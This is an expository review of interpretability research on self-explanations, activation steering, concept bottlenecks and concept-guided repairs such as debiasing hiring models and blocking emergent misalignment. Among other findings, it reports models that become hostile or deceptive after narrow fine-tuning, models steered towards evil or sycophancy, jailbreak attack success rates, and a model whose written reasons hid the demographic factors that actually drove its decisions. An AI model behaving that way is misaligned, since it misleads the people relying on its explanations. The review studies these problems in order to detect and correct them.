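In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of model size in ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to change their own answer. Validity, the share of edits that did change the answer, rose strongly with size (correlation 0.87), and each doubling in size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

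The table shows the share of edits that changed the model's answer, averaged over three prompts. The middle column is calculated from the published results.

| Family and task | Smallest model (1B or 1.5B) | 7B or 8B | Largest model (70B or 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 4% | 90% | 89% |
| Qwen, film reviews | 12% | 74% | 87% |
| Llama, sentence pairs | 20% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen, sentence pairs | 51% | 84% | 94% |

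Much of the improvement comes from how poorly the smallest models did. On film reviews, Llama gained nothing between 8 and 70 billion parameters. This helps reconcile the results with Mayne and colleagues' finding of no clear link between general ability and success. Their open models all had at least 27 billion parameters, and their test also measured whether a change was larger than necessary.

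Other evidence on model size is mixed. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues say smaller models' explanations are more often valid, but their figures don't show this. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six datasets, while the Gemma and Mistral results varied by task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested how well explanations help other models predict an answer, found steady improvement with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among proprietary models. Even for the strongest models tested, about 6% to 8% of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

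The prompt can also make a counterfactual look better than it is. Kalyvas and colleagues tried a prompt that had the model list the words behind its answer and then change only those. The edits were smaller and more closely matched the words people marked as important, but they did not change the model's answer more reliably. An overseer who judged the edits by how sensible they looked could therefore choose the worse explanation.

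None of these studies of self-generated counterfactuals limited the edits to ones a person could honestly make. A model can turn a negative film review into a positive one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but an applicant can honestly edit her CV this way only if the new words are true.

### Predicting the effect of a change, or testing it

Training can make models better at predicting their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected answers, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

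The researchers then trained models on thousands of such results. Each model received its own earlier response and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change its behaviour. Training improved these predictions substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on a separate test with hints planted in the questions. Training the models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. Judging a proposed change and explaining what should change are therefore different skills, and the applicant usually needs the explanation first.

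Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and run the model on the result, instead of asking the model to predict the effect. An employer could test its advice to a rejected applicant by running the model on an edited copy of the CV. If the model still doesn't recommend an interview, the reason given for the rejection may be wrong, or there may be a second one.

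## Whether changing a model's internal concepts corrects its answers

If a model that screens CVs registers little leadership in a CV that clearly describes it, an overseer with access to the model's activations can raise its internal value for leadership without changing the CV. This is a useful way to correct errors only if it corrects many more answers than it makes wrong, and works better than a random change or a plain instruction in the prompt.

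### Three ways to intervene

With a concept bottleneck, the overseer overwrites the values that look wrong and lets the model finish its computation. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, give the formula for Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues built. The value of a concept c is

weight_c = σ(w_c · h + b_c)

Here h is the model's activation, w_c and b_c are learned numbers that detect the concept, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, weight_c. The model multiplies each concept's value by that concept's vector, e_c, and adds up the results. Overwriting the value with a target t therefore adds (t − weight_c)e_c to the sum. The overseer's edit applies at every token.

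With a sparse autoencoder, the overseer fixes, or clamps, the strength of one feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. The encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths, and the overseer replaces the strength z_f of feature f with a target t. The decoder turns the edited list back into an activation, and the procedure adds back whatever part of h the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

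h′ = h + (t − z_f)d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction in the decoder.

Steering along a direction uses the formula given earlier, h′ = h + αv. A common way to find v is to average the activations over examples that have the concept, subtract the average over examples that lack it, and scale the result to length 1.

All three edits add a vector to the activations. With a bottleneck or a feature, the amount added depends on how strongly the concept is already active, while with a plain direction it is the same for every case.

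### The case for correcting concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. In the original version, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts, so a correction has a known effect. For example, if leadership has a weight of 2 and the model misreads a CV and gives it 0 for leadership instead of 1, correcting that value adds 2 to the score. The person making the correction also knows what the CV says, which the model got wrong.

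De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, applied the idea to restaurant and drug reviews. One of their models also adds up weighted concepts, but it computes new weights for each text, so a person must check that text's weights to know what a correction will do.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, scaled the design up to datasets with more than 500,000 texts. Their classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned models, with 94.1% against 94.6% on film reviews and 98.1% against 97.8% on Yelp reviews. These figures don't show whether overwriting a concept corrects errors, and one training step could interfere with such corrections. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a second model scores how well each text matches them. Sun and colleagues then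 set the score to 0 for any concept that belongs to a class other than the text's correct one. If "friendly staff" is a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the staff gets a training score of 0 for it. Someone who raised the model's "friendly staff" score for such a review would be describing the review accurately but might push the model towards the wrong answer.

Both teams also built bottleneck models that write text. Sun and colleagues' chatbot detects toxic requests and lets users control its response. Madsen and colleagues present concept steering as a way to correct Steerling-8B without retraining it.

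The best recent results for steering along directions come from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They noticed that an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method lets the strength vary:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

They trained w, b and v to imitate a successful prompt's effect on the activations. In one test, they steered three small models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. When answers were as coherent as with a prompt, steering at every layer produced stronger traits than prompting did in all three models (for example, 83.9 against 71.6 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B). Adding single-layer steering to a prompt also raised the rate at which Gemma-2-9B followed formatting instructions from 85.7% to 93.1%,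 with almost no loss of coherence.

### Steering compared with prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte's success is unusual. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two versions of Gemma-2. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is 0 if any score is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

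The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning of activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning of a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
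| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model. Choosing autoencoder features that detected a concept better did not improve steering either. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so a method can score well here without showing much about how the model works.

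Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen matched autoencoder features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each forum, and an overseer who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

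Heyman and Vandeputte's method scored higher than prompting on AxBench, 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. But the benchmark's three scores don't measure most of what steering might damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than a prompt also caused more side effects overall. On the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered the answers' relevance by 0.48, while a prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

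The damage also grew when Yang and colleagues gave instructions in languages other than English. One method had nearly the same effect on the concept (0.79 and 0.80 points), but the loss of relevance it caused rose from 0.34 to 0.72. An employer who tested steering only on English CVs would miss this larger loss.

AxBench and its successors mostly test whether a method can add a concept to an answer, such as a mention of a bridge. This is a different task from making a model account for something it missed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the concepts in these benchmarks are often narrow because they come from autoencoder features.

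### Four methods on missed medical hazards

Basu and colleagues tested whether changing a model's internals can correct serious errors. The models' task was to identify which of 400 short medical cases contained a hazard that required action, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 contained hazards. Three physicians decided on the correct answers.

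Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65. Yet a probe on Qwen's activations could tell hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues then tried four methods of turning this information into better answers:

- In Steerling, they selected the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and overwrote their values.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards and clamped the top 20.
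- They traced how Qwen's preferred next words changed from layer to layer, chose the layer where caught and missed hazards differed most (layer 22), and added the average difference between the two groups there.
- They added the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

The table shows how many missed hazards each change corrected and how many correct detections it turned into misses. The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote.

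| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken | Random change of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 26 corrected, 29 broken |
| Hazard concepts set to the high end of their values in caught hazards | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) | – |
| Hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 broken |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) | – |
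| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | – |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 7 corrected, 7 broken |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | Not run |

Only the directions, applied at high strength, did more good than harm. With the best one, Qwen would have detected 80 of the 144 hazards instead of 65. Basu and colleagues conclude that models can represent a hazard almost perfectly without acting on it, and that current methods can't reliably fix this.

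### How much the medical test can show

The conclusion about bottlenecks is based on Steerling, a model that could barely distinguish hazards from harmless cases. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Basu and colleagues ran no probe on it, so there is no evidence that it held the information needed to tell them apart. They describe its concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

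Of the five fixed values that Basu and colleagues tried, the best was 0, which suppresses the hazard concepts, although someone who wanted a model to notice hazards would raise them. The concepts' average value was already only about 0.05, so setting them to 0 changed them very little, yet more than half of the correct detections disappeared. Chance may explain much of this, because Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers with some randomness and mention turning it off only for the direction experiments. If Steerling had simply answered again, with the same detection rate and no link to its first answers, it would have corrected about 30 of the 85 misses and lost about 30 of the 47 detections. The results with the random concepts were close to this, at 26 corrected and 29 lost.

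The experiment gives no sign that concept steering helps, but it can't show how much damage the steering did, because nobody reran the model without a change for comparison. It also differs from what Koh and colleagues proposed, which was that a person would look at a case and correct a concept the model had misread. In this experiment, a statistical procedure chose 20 concepts and gave them preset values.

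Basu and colleagues found that clamping features didn't change a single output, even at double strength. They had trained the autoencoder on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average 1,455 features were active at once, compared with about ten in the sparsest autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the clamping. But a fault in the code would have produced the same result, and they report no test on a behaviour that steering is known to affect. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that clamping well-trained features would fail.

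The best direction looks more promising, with a net gain of 10 correct answers. A random direction, tested at half that strength, corrected 3 answers and broke 9, a net loss of 6. But Basu and colleagues calculated the best direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They also don't report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged. A model that flags more cases overall will catch more hazards even if it is no better at recognising them.

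The scoring adds further doubt. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent ones such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised the count of Qwen's unsteered detections from 65 to 105. About half of the 79 misses were therefore probably correct answers in different words, and some of the 19 corrections may have been only changes of wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring treats steered and unsteered answers alike, but that doesn't resolve the problem if steering changes the phrasing.

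The probe's AUROC of 0.982 probably overstates how much information about hazards Qwen's activations contain. Most of the hazards came from the physician's cases and most of the harmless ones from real messages, so a probe that could only tell these two sources apart would already have an AUROC of about 0.83. The activations probably do contain some information about hazards, because 0.982 is much higher than that. Basu and colleagues also report a gap of 53 percentage points between the AUROC and a detection rate, but these are different measures and can't be subtracted from each other.

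There is little evidence on how changing a model's internal concepts compares with simply prompting it. Basu and colleagues added a reminder about urgent symptoms to Steerling's prompt, but they show the result only in a chart and report no such test for Qwen.

### A second test with more controls

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) fills some of these gaps by testing Llama-3.1-8B on 1,273 medical exam questions. It focuses on errors the model could avoid, where it answered the question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but incorrectly in another. A probe separated these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only somewhat better than always guessing the more common kind (66.7%).

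Liu tried 29 versions of steering along fixed directions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The steering did affect the model. It changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three versions that Liu examined in detail, and the same code could steer the model towards refusing requests. But it made about as many correct answers wrong as it corrected, or more. Steering on every question along the direction shared by the different kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the direction for the avoidable errors corrected 131 answers and made 177 correct answers wrong, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

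Prompts did no better, as none of the ten that Liu tested reliably helped. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. A small network that Liu trained to edit the activations corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. Having the model answer ten times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but took ten times as much compute.

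Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence against adding a fixed vector to correct medical reasoning in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They provide much less evidence about edits that adapt to each case. Two methods that do adapt, Liu's trained network and the one from Heyman and Vandeputte, did better than a fixed vector. Neither study tested a frontier model.

### Why a readable concept may not control the output

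As noted earlier, a probe can read a concept that the model ignores. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the output depends on the score u · h, and a probe reads the concept as w · h. Adding αw to the activations changes the two by

change in the probe's reading = α(w · w)
change in the output score = α(u · w)

The first is positive whenever α is, but the second is zero if u and w are at right angles. For example, h could consist of two numbers that nearly always rise and fall together, while the output depends only on the first. A probe on the second number would be almost perfect, but raising that number would not change the output. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

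A change in the probe's reading therefore does not prove that steering controls the model's output. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports nearly perfect success at pushing a probe's reading to a chosen extreme, and separately used a language model to judge whether the text had changed as intended.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three claims about a concept. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe can read it in cases like those the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the part of the input that the concept depends on. It is steerable only if moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour as a real change in the input would. Basu and colleagues' probe meets the first standard. To meet the second, it would have to stay accurate when,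 for example, someone replaces a dangerous dose with a safe one in an otherwise identical case.

Steering along a direction can also disturb reasoning that the model needs. This happened in Liu's experiment with the direction for the avoidable errors, because about 88% of it overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers. The direction for refusing requests barely overlapped with the error directions, and steering along it worked. Liu suggests measuring this overlap before steering, though two directions are too few to establish a rule.

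Timing may also matter. Liu's probe scored 54.4% on activations from just before the model began to answer, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The signal appeared while the model was writing, when the error may already have begun.

In other cases, an activation contains the concept in a form the model's output layer can't use directly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares what the output layer can decode from an activation before and after a small trained network transforms it. A large difference indicates this problem, and adding a vector is then unlikely to work.

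Concept bottleneck models should avoid most of these problems because their answers are meant to depend on the named concepts. But in Steerling, 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01, and Basu and colleagues infer that the concepts contributed very little to the result. Steerling also lets some information bypass the named concepts, and leakage can make the labels misleading.

Failed steering doesn't prove that a concept has no influence. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer responded after small changes to the tokens and layers used to find the steering direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a case in which steering along a direction changes what a model does, even though standard decoders can't read the task from the model's activations.

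Suppose an auditor finds that adding an "age" direction makes a screening model reject more CVs. This proves that age, or something close to it, can be used to change the decision, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that concluding the model uses such a variable when nobody intervenes requires further assumptions. To show that age affected real decisions, the auditor would still need pairs of CVs that differ only in age.

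### Using the reading without the intervention

Even when changing a concept can't correct an answer, the concept may still help identify wrong answers. Liu trained another probe to estimate whether each answer was correct. When the model withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. The probe was far from reliable, with an AUROC of 0.61 on the test questions, but it did better than the five other measures of uncertainty Liu compared it with. It also needed only one answer per question.

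Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using their probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This requires less than steering does, because the probe only has to be right more often than the model when they disagree, whether or not the model uses the signal. For example, if a model rejected a CV for lacking strong leadership but a probe detected it, a recruiter could check the CV.

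## Whether concept explanations guide better prompts and retraining

An overseer can rewrite a model's prompt or retrain it instead of changing its activations. Either change affects every later CV, and an explanation might show which words, features or training examples to change. The explanation helps only if people would not have found an equally good repair without it.

### Editing a prompt with ConceptX

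Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, introduced ConceptX, which scores the words in a prompt by their effect on the meaning of the answer. It treats the model as a black box and works in three steps:

1. A program picks out the content words, such as nouns and verbs, and keeps those with many links in ConceptNet, a large network of related words.
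2. It draws random subsets of these words. For each subset S, it keeps the chosen words in the prompt and deletes the others, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. The model then answers the altered prompt.
3. It measures how close each answer is in meaning to a target text t, which can be the original answer, another text or a single word such as "harmful".

For a subset S of the words, the closeness of the model's answer f(S) to the text t is v(S) = cos(e(f(S)), e(t)), where e turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A word's score is the average of v over the subsets that contain the word, minus the average over those that don't. If v averages 0.80 with the word and 0.55 without it, the word scores 0.25. This score approximates a Shapley value, the quantity SHAP is based on.

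The "concepts" here are single words, so ConceptX could highlight "managed" or "team" in a CV but couldn't identify "leadership" as a concept unless that word appeared.

In a test for gender bias, Amara and colleagues added "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to instructions designed to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the 240 cases, while TokenSHAP, a token-level method, did so in fewer than 10%. ConceptX probably owes part of this advantage to ignoring words such as "the", which leaves fewer candidates. The researchers also knew which word to look for, and an auditor with the same suspicion could swap "woman" for "man" and compare the answers directly.

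A test of prompt edits used 1,113 prompts written to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B. The word that an explanation ranked as most responsible for the answer was deleted from each prompt, and another model judged whether the new answer was safe.

| Change to the prompt | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Delete a random word | 38.3% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 32.8% |
| Delete the word chosen by TokenSHAP | 31.2% |
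| Delete the word chosen by ConceptX (best version) | 24.2% |
| Delete the word chosen by GPT-4o mini | 23.3% |
| Add a standard safety reminder | 22.3% |

ConceptX and the reminder differ by about 21 prompts, too few to prove that the reminder is better. But the reminder is a fixed text that requires no word scoring, whereas ConceptX has to run the model many times on each prompt. Deleting a word also changes the request, and the test contained only attacks, so it doesn't show how often deletion would spoil a harmless request.

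ConceptX was also worse than GPT-4o mini at finding the word that gave a film review its tone. Amara and colleagues argue that their method is more transparent and reproducible than asking a model or adding a reminder. This could matter to an auditor who has to document how the model behaves, but someone who only wants safer answers would choose the reminder.

### Comparing explanations with simpler methods

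Orgad and colleagues criticise interpretability research for "grading on a curve", meaning comparing its methods only with one another. ConceptX looks like a success when compared with TokenSHAP, but Orgad and colleagues would ask what an explanation adds to ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning.

They call research actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. How actionable it is depends on its concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies an action, and its validation, meaning how well it demonstrates that the action helps. For example, a published edit with measured benefits is both concrete and validated, while the statement "This could inform safety work" is neither.

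Orgad and colleagues' examples of success include methods for changing single facts in a model's weights. They also cite researchers who traced a robot's performance to individual training demonstrations and got the best results yet with a third of the data, and others who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. They credit interpretability research with inspiring representation fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, which did better than concept steering on AxBench. Only the chess example depends on a person understanding a concept. In the others, an insight into how models work led to a tool that people can use without any explanation of a particular output.

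Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such successes are a small part of the literature and give several reasons. Journals and conferences accept new methods that have no demonstrated use, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, or omit comparisons with strong alternatives. The tools also require expertise. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to report what their findings make possible, though they don't think every study needs an immediate use.

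### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) describes one of the best-known repairs guided by concepts. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies using misleading data, in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession in only 61.9% of cases and their gender in 87.4%.

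The researchers found 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They read passages that activated each feature, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and removed them. This raised the classifier's accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered how often its answers matched gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the edited classifier on the same misleading data raised its accuracy on profession to 93.1%.

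*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later retest of the original method (SHIFT), found a simpler solution. It deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. The table compares the two approaches. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled least well.

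| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on misleading data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, same layer of the model | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, earlier layer | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

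At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting words worked slightly less well than removing features, but a developer who was free to choose the layer would have done as well without any features. Deleting words worked this well because much of what the features captured was the presence of particular words. In the retest, removing only the ten features that come straight after the model's word embeddings, where each word still has a fixed representation, already gave an accuracy of 85.6%. According to the retest paper, the task was too easy to validate the method, but this doesn't show that the method is bad.

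Deleting words works only if someone already suspects that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require this, since a person who reads the features could discover a shortcut nobody had thought of. This is the best argument for using a concept explanation here. But the people who judged the features had designed the experiment around gender, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone without that knowledge would have noticed the problem.

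In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) compared the two approaches on a harder task, predicting from discharge notes which intensive-care patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Models trained for this task can learn from a note's template instead of the patient's condition. A language model labelled the autoencoder features in three rounds, and the researchers suppressed a feature during training if the model classed it as an artefact of formatting or anonymisation every time.

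This method had a higher AUROC than ordinary fine-tuning in five of eight configurations, and a higher AUROC than deleting the artefacts from the text in seven, though never by more than 0.03. In a separate test, suppressing the artefact features improved predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. The labels therefore contained useful information. All the notes came from one hospital, so the study didn't test whether the method helps at another hospital with different templates, which is the main reason for removing artefacts.

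### Blocking concepts during training

Fine-tuning can also teach a model things that nobody intended. Models trained to write insecure code or give bad medical advice sometimes become hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to prevent such side effects. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

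1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, runs the copy and the original on the same texts, and finds the main directions in which their activations differ.
2. A person or a language model reads the passages that most activate each direction and selects the unwanted ones.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original model while removing those directions from its activations: h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are the unwanted directions.

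The model has to learn the task without using these directions. After training, the developer stops removing them and the model runs normally.

Riché and colleagues tested CAFT in nine setups, each with a trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. In one, the model was trained on French text giving reckless advice about extreme sports, and was supposed to learn to answer in French without learning to be reckless. CAFT was not among the methods with the best average trade-off between the two traits, although the estimates were uncertain. The researchers also obtained the unwanted directions differently from Casademunt and colleagues, so this was not an exact replication.

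Inoculation prompting, one of the methods with a better trade-off, changes the training examples rather than the activations. The developer adds an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" to the examples and leaves it out after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad advice, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit. The method works poorly when the original model can't follow the instruction or refuses to. In three setups of this kind, CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting.

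Inoculation prompting can also leave the behaviour dormant. Riché and colleagues found that related prompts brought it back, including some that told the model not to be evil. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced this effect by using an ordinary prompt for a small set of clean examples, which on average also preserved more of the wanted trait. On one task in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), this selective version did better than the adapters that Riché and colleagues had proposed as an improvement.

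Other studies show that blocking internal directions during training can greatly reduce unwanted behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 25.3% of answers were misaligned after two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.024% when the researchers blocked a small set of directions during training. Blocking random directions did not have this effect, and removing the directions from an already misaligned model helped only partly. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found that setting four features to zero while the model ran left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, whereas fine-tuning with those features at zero reduced it to 0%.

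Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows when fine-tuning pushes any of 20 chosen features past its value in the original model, in the direction associated with misalignment. λ sets the penalty's strength. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by 4.1%. This trade-off was better than with inoculation prompting, and penalizing random features instead didn't work as well. But misalignment gradually returned as training continued, apparently because the model had come to rely on other features in the same layer.

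These results support intervening in a model's internals, but they provide less evidence about concept-level explanations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose features by their effects, which didn't require understanding what the features meant. A feature qualified if strengthening it made the original model misaligned and weakening it helped repair a misaligned one.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, remove spurious correlations without using features. They fine-tune a model normally, find the strongest direction of change in each adjusted weight matrix, and then start again while preventing change along those directions. For a model trained on insecure code, this removed all the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance, a better result than that of the methods they tested that need a label for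 the unwanted concept. They also object to removing a concept entirely, as CAFT does during training, because the model may need it for legitimate parts of the task. Their proof assumes that the unwanted pattern is stronger and more uniform than the task.

Someone still has to decide that the pattern is unwanted. In another of their experiments, financial advice from Reddit moved a model's political views to the right. The same procedure could just as easily block something the developer wanted the model to learn, so they suggest inspecting the directions first. An explanation can help someone decide whether a pattern is unwanted, even if the repair doesn't need one.

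### Reducing bias in hiring

Prompts failed more clearly in a study of CV screening. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. With a short, generic prompt, instructions not to discriminate kept the differences in interview rates close to zero. But when the researchers added details from a real company's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Four anti-bias instructions didn't reliably prevent this.

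The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. They took the average activations for two groups, such as men and women, from a separate set of invented cases. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They applied this edit at every layer and token:

h′ = h − (u · h − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Multiplying out gives u · h′ = b, so every candidate ends up at the same neutral point along u.

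The edit usually brought the difference in interview rates below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as a historically Black one, which would remain on a CV after the name was removed. When the models had shown no bias before the edit, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit that set the direction to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

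The hiring edit worked much better than the attempts to correct missed medical hazards by steering. This may be because steering had to turn each wrong answer into a right one, while the hiring edit only had to make candidates alike in one respect, which doesn't require knowing whom the employer should interview.

Karvonen and Marks also mention an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models. That attempt roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to other prompts, so success may depend on the model and the type of edit. Even when interview rates are equal, race may still affect individual decisions, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

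The repair relied on concepts, since the researchers had to specify race and gender to find the directions. But they discovered the bias by comparing interview rates, not from an explanation, and the models' written reasons would have misled them. For 63 CVs where the demographic details reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The edit worked better than prompting in the study, but the researchers didn't compare it with fine-tuning the model on balanced decisions.

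### Who can make these repairs

An applicant can't use any of these methods, because even ConceptX would require her to run the employer's model many times. A recruiter with permission to edit the prompt can add a reminder or test a word's effect. But the hiring study shows that an instruction that works in a simple test may fail once the prompt describes a real company.

An employer that rents a model may be able to fine-tune it through the provider's service. It could then delete gendered words from the training examples or add inoculation prompts, since both methods change only the text. Removing directions from the activations requires access to the weights, so Karvonen and Marks could test this edit only on open models, though they also found bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

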